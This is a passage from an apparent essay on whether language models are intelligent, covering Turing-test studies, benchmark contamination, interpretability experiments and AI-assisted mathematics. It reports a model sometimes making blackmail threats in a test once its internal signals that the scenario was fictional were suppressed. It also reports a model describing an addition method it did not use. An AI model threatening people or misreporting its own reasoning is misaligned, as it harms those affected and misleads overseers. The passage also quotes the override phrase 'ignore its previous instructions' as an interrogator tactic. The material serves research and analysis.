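Only part of this argument about consciousness applies to intelligence. In both cases, an outward sign is weaker evidence once someone has copied it. But there is no agreed test for consciousness that a mimic would fail, whereas intelligence is at least partly the ability to do things, and we can often check whether a system has done them. A harmless snake can copy a rattlesnake's pattern without having venom, but if it also copied the venom, its bite would be just as dangerous.

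*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues, on the other side, that if a machine matched a person in every observable respect, it would be inconsistent to attribute consciousness to only one of them on the basis of those observations. This is correct, but Maudlin, Schwitzgebel and Pober also rely on what they know about the machine's history, which differs from a person's.

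### Whether the known mechanism is explanation enough

In his letter to *Nature* (volume 652, page 534), Vannacci also argues from what we know about the machine. He says that only the human mind is a black box. In his view, we have no other explanation of what people say when we attribute intelligence to them, but we do have one for an LLM, because engineers designed it to predict tokens and we know how they did so. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, his longer account in Italian, adds that such a system is complex but not mysterious. He accepts that AGI is possible, but would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the system's behavior.

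No machine could provide that evidence, however intelligent, because a machine's behavior always comes from its mechanism. The demand has the same weakness as Feser's comparison with stage magic, because people would also fail to meet it once neuroscientists could fully explain what human brains do.

The explanation is also less complete than Vannacci suggests, because training explains why the network predicts well but not how. Similarly, a choir's rule of admitting only people who can sing an unfamiliar piece from sheet music explains why every member can do it, but not how.

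Vannacci's argument is more persuasive as a reason to choose the higher number in the second row of the table. We know of a process that would make an LLM sound intelligent even if it weren't, but of no such process in other people. The number still depends on the behavior, though. Training on legal writing makes a plausible legal essay likely, with or without understanding, but learning to sound plausible isn't enough to make a correct answer to a new mathematical problem likely.

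### What people judge in a Turing test

Imitation should be easiest in conversation, and the best evidence about it there comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). (Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.) Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, then decided which was the person. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had only eight messages. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

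The researchers told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also gave the models the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, writes very short replies and does "not have expansive world knowledge."

| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
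| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Students chose it 69 percent of the time and online participants 76 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Two comparisons suggest that the test measures something other than intelligence. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and summarize research. And the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing its weights, so the model could solve the same problems with or without it. GPT-4.5 passed more often when told to write less and act as if it knew less, much like the machine Turing imagined making arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

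The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen had already found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that people judged mainly by style and by social and emotional traits. In their 2025 paper, they call the Turing test "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness."

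Jones and Bergen argue that the result is more than a trick, because a model has to seem more human than the real person it competes with, and bad spelling alone won't achieve that. They also think it matters little whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote the persona, since developers could train a model to behave that way without a persona prompt. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines can pass for people, but the 37 percentage points gained from a change of style matter a good deal if the question is whether machines are intelligent.

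The most successful interrogators said something strange to see how the other party would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. Few interrogators tried these approaches. Both fit the third row of the probability table, because human conversation offers few examples of how to respond to them.

### Gamed benchmarks

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence than conversation, including exams and olympiad problems. In their reply in *Nature* (volume 650, page 792) and its longer version, Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that developers can game benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models. They say that as the financial stakes have risen, developers have increasingly trained models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them, which they compare to teaching to the test.

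Developers can also train a system on a benchmark's questions by accident. A reader at Leiter Reports who works on computer vision explains that developers collect as much of the internet as they can, which may include the questions and their answers. Some benchmarks use secret questions, but then outsiders can't judge how good those questions are.

Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but its training data included 30 of them with answers. If it memorized those 30 and solves 60 percent of the other 70, it scores 72. That score overstates its ability but is still some evidence of it, and the model would score about 60 on a new set of equally difficult questions. Leakage is therefore a good reason to discount scores on old tests, but it gives little reason to discount scores on new ones.

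Four days before the commentary, *Nature* published Humanity's Last Exam, a test intended to be much harder to game. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large consortium describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions written by specialists, each with a clear answer that is easy to check but hard to find quickly online. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. According to a reader at Leiter Reports, the first models tested got between 2 and 14 percent right. Another reader soon pointed out that newer models had surpassed the published results for this kind of test.

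The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading." That is too strong if a test is only meant to measure whether the answers are correct, since a correct translation of a Roman tombstone is correct whoever produces it. But examiners usually also use the answers to infer what the candidate understands beyond those particular questions, and that inference may be sound for people but not for LLMs.

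### Correct definitions and failed applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined that step in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose that everyone either knows that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, thinks the pattern is 5-8-5, or thinks any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner can then ask whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. Only those who know the rule will say no, so one question is enough to identify them.

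The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. In its notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant example as correct or incorrect, f* is the right interpretation, and F_h is the set of interpretations people might have. A set of examples S is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation in F_h that labels all of S the way f* does.

An LLM's interpretation may lie outside F_h. The LLM might reject the 5-8-5 poem and then accept one with lines of 4, 7 and 5 syllables, a combination of answers that none of our imagined people would give. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

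"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to recognize, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time at both producing and editing examples.

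For recognition, the paper reports a rate of 0.55, which is the error rate doubled so that 1 would mean guessing. The models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would have been wrong half the time.

In another experiment, models judged examples they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so in less than 2 percent. In a third procedure, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. Here o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, so training in reasoning had not removed the problem.

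These results support the claim that a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person, but they are less conclusive about how much weaker. The paper gives examples of mistakes that its authors think no person who understood the concept would make, but it doesn't report how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story about someone's marriage. The models also date from early 2025 or before, at least a year before Chen and colleagues made their claim.

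Research from 2025 found related gaps by other methods. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately when important inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This suggests the models reached their answers by some means other than the evidence a doctor would use. They also cite a study, by a team that included Quattrociocchi, comparing how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the text said that the matter was uncertain.

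The news study comes close to testing intelligence as Salvaggio defines it, the ability to produce and resolve doubt. It found that models and people behaved differently, so good answers don't necessarily conceal the difference. But if Salvaggio counts the models' failure as evidence, he could hardly dismiss a later model that withheld judgment where people do.

### Training can also produce the ability

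Students train for exams too, often on past papers, and we still take a good result as evidence that they know the subject. One reason is that students have limited memory and time, so most find it easier to learn chemistry than to memorize every question an examiner might ask. An LLM can memorize far more, so the comparison is weaker when the likely questions resemble ones in its training data.

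But LLMs also have limited memory. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 billion ways to multiply two of them. A system could store every answer, but storing the multiplication table up to nine times nine and a rule for carrying would take much less space. Training that rewards correct products, including ones the system has not seen before, therefore favors a system that can multiply, even if engineers wanted only text that looked like a person's arithmetic.

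So selection for the signs of an ability can produce the ability itself. A reader responding to the blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* makes this point more generally, suggesting that systems selected to mimic human speech may have acquired abilities that go beyond it. Training makes an unintelligent system more likely to look intelligent, but it may also make a system more likely to be intelligent. Raising the starting probability from 50 to 70 percent for this reason would change the result in the second row of the table from 53 to 72 percent.

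How much to raise the standard of evidence depends on the ability. A system has to multiply in order to imitate correct multiplication reliably, but to imitate a sympathetic letter it needs only the words that sympathetic people use, and it has millions of examples to learn from. The objection from imitation is therefore strong only where sounding right is enough to succeed.

The same blog post also argues against abandoning behavior as evidence, because we know which inner structures matter for thought only from finding them in creatures that already behaved intelligently. People came to regard the octopus as intelligent because of what it can do, although its nervous system is very unlike ours. Palminteri and Wu likewise argue that researchers had to agree on behavioral signs of consciousness before they could look for its mechanisms. Evidence from inside an LLM can help researchers decide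 between explanations of its behavior, but they will still need behavior to interpret what they find.

### Which behavior still counts

Fluency, a confident or modest tone, and statements about an inner life are now very weak evidence, because human writing is full of them and training directly rewards many of them. Giving definitions and answering standard exam questions are better evidence, but only to the extent that the questions are new and the model can also use what it has explained.

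Correct solutions to new problems are much stronger evidence when someone can check them. AI systems now write mathematical proofs, for example, and a proof that only sounds right will fail when a computer checks it line by line. But a chess program also solves new problems with checkable answers, and nobody concludes that it has general intelligence. Such success shows ability in one field, so Chen and colleagues need examples from many fields, preferably ones where the same shortcut wouldn't work.

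Tests that change familiar rules are useful because text from the internet offers little for a model to copy. An examiner could ask a model to play chess with bishops that move like knights, apply an invented tax law, or find the fault in an invented machine from its description, and could check each answer. If a system did well, it would be hard to explain its answers as imitation of anything in particular, though it might still lack feelings or be a poor judge of a client's real interests.

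Adequate conversation, the commentary's first level of evidence, is almost no help in deciding between Chen and colleagues' explanation and Salvaggio's. The olympiad medals help more, because the problems are new each year and a wrong proof earns few marks however well it reads. Creative and practical reasoning, which the commentary places at the same expert level as the medals, is harder to assess because the judges are often people who can be swayed by style.

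## What happens inside a language model between prompt and answer

In Salvaggio's account, an LLM breaks up the user's text, shuffles it and recompresses it into a reply that looks knowledgeable. If that is all it does, a functionalist who looked inside for anything like a belief or inference would find only rearranged words. Researchers can check this because they can read and change every number in a network, even if they don't know what most of them do.

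### From prompt to next token

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Suppose the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The software splits the prompt into tokens and uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The network also uses each token's position, since word order affects meaning.

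The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. At the word "is", the network computes a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with another list, the key, at each position up to that point. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and scales the sum to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where the first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰). If those positions hold "Dallas", "capital" and "Fact", the information that arrives at "is" will be mostly about Dallas. Each layer does many such calculations in parallel, with different weights.

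Between the attention layers, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the vector at each position separately, multiplying it by large grids of learned weights. The MLPs seem to supply much of the model's stored knowledge. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", so any information the network adds about Texas comes from weights set during training.

Each layer adds its result to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more grid to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the computation succeeds, "Austin" gets the highest probability.

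### Where the picture of shuffling fits

Salvaggio's description is partly accurate. The software breaks the text into pieces, and attention mixes information from different pieces. He is also right that the output passes through a bottleneck. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, of information, while the vector used to compute it contains thousands of numbers. A chain of thought also expands the prompt, as he says, because the model's own text becomes part of its next input.

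Each token keeps its position while the layers compute new vectors there, so no step rearranges the words. Outputting one token at a time also restricts the flow of information less than it seems to, because attention at each new token can use the vectors at all earlier positions, including intermediate results that never became words.

Salvaggio's phrase "untethered to anything but the prompt" leaves out training, which is the bigger problem, as it was with the boiling point of mercury. A network with random weights would put the same prompt through the same kinds of layers but produce gibberish.

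This doesn't show that the model infers anything, because training might have linked "capital", "state" and "Dallas" directly to "Austin". To find out, researchers have to look at what the vectors represent.

### How researchers find a feature and test it

In an early study of this kind, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The training data didn't show the board, yet almost all the moves the network learned to produce were legal, and the researchers could read the state of each square from its internal vectors. When they altered the vectors as if a disc had changed color, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

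The alteration is important because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A car's fuel gauge, for example, shows how much fuel is left, but pushing the needle to empty won't stop the engine. If changing the information in a network changes the answer as predicted, the network does use it.

LLMs are harder to interpret than the Othello network, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a substitute for the MLP neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The substitute has 30 million "features", few of which are active at any moment. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to Houston, the Alamo and Texan senators would get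 the label "Texas".

They then trace which active features influence which others and draw a graph of the steps that may have led to the answer. Since the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing or boosting groups of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust either to fit the result.

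These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without saying how common those mechanisms are. Their graphs also take the attention weights as given instead of explaining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability among the problems with extracting features, because repeating the procedure from a new random start can produce different features.

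### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

For the prompt about Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

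They also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with the added word 70 percent of the time. The model still produces one token at a time, but it chose the early words of the line based on a word it hadn't written yet. The planning covered only a few words, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

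The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

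The model's explanation supports Salvaggio, but its addition doesn't. The model had learned from human text how people explain addition, and it gave that explanation even though the network had done something different. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a list of references, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. Memorized text about 36 and 59 couldn't be reused in this way.

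Some features aren't tied to the words of any one language either. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active in the middle layers. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. Anthropic adds that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is hard to describe as moving the user's words around, since the same features work on different words.

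### What the 2026 experiments add

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a larger study, mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that could affect what the model says later, even if they don't affect the next word. For each layer, they calculated how much a tiny change to each number in the vector would change each number in the final vectors, at that position and later ones. They averaged these rates of change over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J. For any vector h in that layer, they can then compute

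softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the grid that turns final vectors into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. In one test, researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" appeared in the list at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though the model wrote only the sentence.

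The researchers can also swap two concepts. If a vector has a strength of 4 in the direction for "spider" and 0.5 in the direction for "ant", they exchange the two numbers and leave everything else in the vector alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives these results:

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
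| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Continent France is in | France → China | Europe | Asia |
| Famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

Making the same swap with France and China also changed the model's answers about language and currency. This is close to the functionalist's test with the shop's closing time, since changing one state changed several answers appropriately.

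These states make up a small part of the activity in the network. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal representation of each of various concepts into the part their method could read as words and the rest. The readable part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. In another test, they told the model to think of something in a category and then tried to change its choice. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 percent, which fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

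Anthropic then removed the strongest readable contents throughout. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. This partly supports Salvaggio, because it shows that a network can produce fluent text while the part it uses for reasoning is disabled. But it doesn't show that the whole model works this way, since the model does much worse at some tasks without that part.

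Salvaggio thought the people who wrote the prompt for the blackmail test had made the outcome inevitable. In a similar test of Sonnet 4.5 from the study, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the internal readout while the model was reading the emails, and it never threatened anyone. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model sometimes made threats. The prompt was the same in both cases, so it alone can't explain the difference.

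All these findings come from a company studying its own product, and the company chose words such as "thought" to describe them. The method can detect only concepts that a single token can name, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. But Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

The study takes its name from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available through a "global workspace". Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, wrote an invited response with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find many parallels, but also point out that the model has no body or lasting memory of events and largely lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity found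 in brains. They suspect that the roughly 25 words active at a time represent far fewer separate ideas.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can also predict well without a coherent representation of what it is predicting. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York City taxi rides. The networks learned to give legal next turns almost always.

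The researchers then tested whether the networks kept track of where the taxi was. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same turns from there, and routes that end at different corners should eventually allow different ones. The networks often failed this test. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions included streets that don't and couldn't exist. Closing 1 percent of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to about 67 percent.

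Finding a route around a closed street means answering a counterfactual question, the kind Chen and colleagues say a system with a world model can answer. By their definition, this network had at best a poor world model of New York, despite its nearly perfect score on ordinary trips. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't rule out this fault. The result doesn't show that a large commercial LLM has it too, because this network was small and had seen only directions.

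### Matching the experts by other means

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues make a similar case about judgment. They asked six LLMs to rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites against fixed criteria. The models correctly identified between 85 and 97 percent of the unreliable sites. They did less well with reliable sites, and two of the models rated about a third of these unreliable. All six tended to misjudge right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than others.

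The models did almost as well without the homepage text. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 when given that text and 0.78 when given only the web address. An F1 score of 1 means no missed sites and no false alarms. This suggests that much of the rating came from what the model had already learned about the site. But a person who reads a lot of news could also use their knowledge to rate a well-known paper from its name.

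In another part of the study, 50 people and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluated 27 Italian sites using the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to openness about ownership, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected 77 percent of the sites that people considered reliable.

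Loru and colleagues conclude that LLMs replace reasoning about content with statistical association. Researchers who ran similar tests write in Scientific American that the models' reasons "bear no resemblance to human reasoning." The evidence doesn't support claims this strong. The participants' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's, so the agents came closer to the experts, partly by favoring a criterion that professional fact-checkers also use.

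The study also examined only what the models wrote, including the keywords they gave to justify their ratings. As the arithmetic example shows, a model can describe a method it didn't use, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of how it reached a verdict, whether they look sensible or shallow. To show that a model relies on word associations, someone would have to find the relevant features and change them.

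### Two ways to argue a mind away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of arguing that LLMs have no mental states. One is based on failures of robustness. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. When it fails at some of them, the ability becomes a worse explanation of its successes. The taxi network is a good example of such a failure.

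They accept that such failures can count as evidence but say an isolated one doesn't settle much, because it may have another cause. For example, LLMs have often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes, and nobody concludes from these that people can't reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though in the story Noah took them.

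It is also hard to say how new a question must be to count as a fair test, or how closely a system must resemble us before we credit it with a belief. These replies work well for single odd mistakes but less well for the taxi network, whose failures form a pattern that points to one specific fault, a bad map.

The other way of arguing is to give an alternative causal explanation of the behavior, based on the model's training or mechanism, and conclude that thought isn't needed to explain it. Vannacci argues this way in a letter to *Nature*, and so does Salvaggio when he says that a procedure for producing language needs no human thoughts. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the alternative must be both incompatible with the explanation in terms of thought and better than it.

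Saying that a language model predicts the next token often neither rules out a description of its intermediate steps nor explains its answer. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin", then "it predicted the next token" and "it worked out that Dallas is in Texas" can both be true, just as a brain does arithmetic by means of nerve signals. But the first description would also have been true if the model had answered "Houston". It gives no reason to expect that replacing Texas with California in the intermediate step would produce "Sacramento", which the explanation with that step correctly predicted.

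Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a causal explanation can succeed for a model's reports of its own feelings. They consider attributions of belief and desire safer, because on some accounts having a belief or desire requires only an internal state with the right content and effects.

Another version of the causal argument is that a model's history rules out understanding altogether. Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that an LLM's text can't be based on a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that training on human preferences might lead a network to represent what readers want, whatever the original training text contained. That is plausible, but like Bender's claim it needs evidence from inside the network. Grzankowski and colleagues remove some bad reasons for denying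 that LLMs have mental states, but they don't show that LLMs have them.

### What "just next-token prediction" leaves out

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) parody the most familiar causal account of an LLM, that it is just a next-token predictor. By the same logic, people are "just next-child producers," because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system, because such a system may be the best way to reach it.

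They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors lived in a world that may have been much richer than a body of text. The comparison also shows only that prediction *could* lead to thought. Evolution selected bacteria for leaving descendants too, and bacteria don't think. The objective defines success, and the data, the network and chance affect how the model achieves it.

Vafa and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they tested two networks trained to predict Othello moves, one on randomly generated games and the other on championship games. By their measures, the first kept track of the board almost perfectly, while the second did much worse. Both had the same objective, so nobody could have told from the objective alone which had learned the board. Barez and colleagues write of neural networks in general that "we specify how models learn, but not what they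 learn."

### What a functionalist should conclude

A functionalist who defines mental states by common sense now has relevant evidence. In the models studied, researchers have found states that Block's look-up table could not have: states that act as steps in an inference, states that shape a line of verse before the model writes it, and single representations used to answer many different questions. By changing these states, researchers have confirmed that each has causes and effects that fit its label.

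Anthropic has also found something like doubt in Claude. When Claude reads code that contains a mistake nobody has mentioned, "ERROR" appears among its internal words, and when it reads search results designed to manipulate it, "fake" and "injection" appear. By Salvaggio's definition, intelligence involves both producing doubt and resolving it. These signals resemble the production of doubt, but the experiments don't show one leading to a check that resolves it, as the pharmacist's phone call does.

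Other roles that mental states play in people are missing too. A person's belief that the shop closes at five lasts until something changes it, and it combines with what the person wants. The states in these experiments exist while the model processes a particular text. No one has shown that they add up to a stable set of beliefs and desires, or that the same kind of mechanism produces most of what an LLM does. A psychofunctionalist, who wants a close match with human psychology, could reasonably refuse to apply almost any mental term to an LLM, particularly one that adds by one method and describes another.

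A functionalist can reach different answers about the same model, depending on the task. A model may use an internal representation of Texas to produce the answer "Austin", yet continue a Spanish passage without using the representation it relies on to name the language. Salvaggio's general denial and Chen and colleagues' general claim both go beyond what researchers have found inside language models.

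## Whether language models can produce new knowledge

Salvaggio says that new knowledge from an LLM is "indirect", limited by the "prompt window" and by "the sense we make of the output." He stops short of saying that LLMs only rearrange their users' words, which would mean they could not solve problems that nobody had solved before. "Prompt window" could mean only what the user types, which makes his claim bold and easy to test. It could also mean everything the model can take into account while it works, including its own earlier reasoning. His claim is then much weaker, because the model can add ideas the user never had.

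Chen and colleagues say that revolutionary discoveries by a machine would end reasonable debate about its intelligence, though they don't think general intelligence requires them. There was little evidence on either claim in February 2026, but there is now a great deal, mostly from mathematics.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2026, the usual examples of new knowledge from language models were solutions to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, were unimpressed by reports that LLMs had solved some of them. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and they added that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. That view was reasonable then. Even in May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof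 Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent had solved only 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

Marcus and his co-authors made their remarks before the following events. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars, along with more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

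On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

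About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November post on the Xena Project blog. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The rest of the collection doesn't depend on those three.

In November AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The second result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows, each formula written out in full has 20! terms, which is more than two quintillion. A shortcut gives the determinant in roughly n³ steps for n rows, or about 8,000 steps for 20 rows. Leslie Valiant conjectured in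 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n matrix by addition and multiplication takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c. This equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), and because the exponent keeps growing with n, the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes, so the exact number of steps needed is still unknown.

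### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude added

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers. It states that, apart from well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For a million, this bound is about 550.

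Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me."

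Alpöge gives one example and says there were tens. Stepanov's older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, or a thousand links for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

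The prompts contained a strategy, so Salvaggio is right that a human was the first node in this network. The proof doesn't show that Claude would have found the strategy alone, but Claude contributed steps that Alpöge had not supplied and did not expect. Other people checked the proof, but Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so there is reason for some caution about how he divides the credit.

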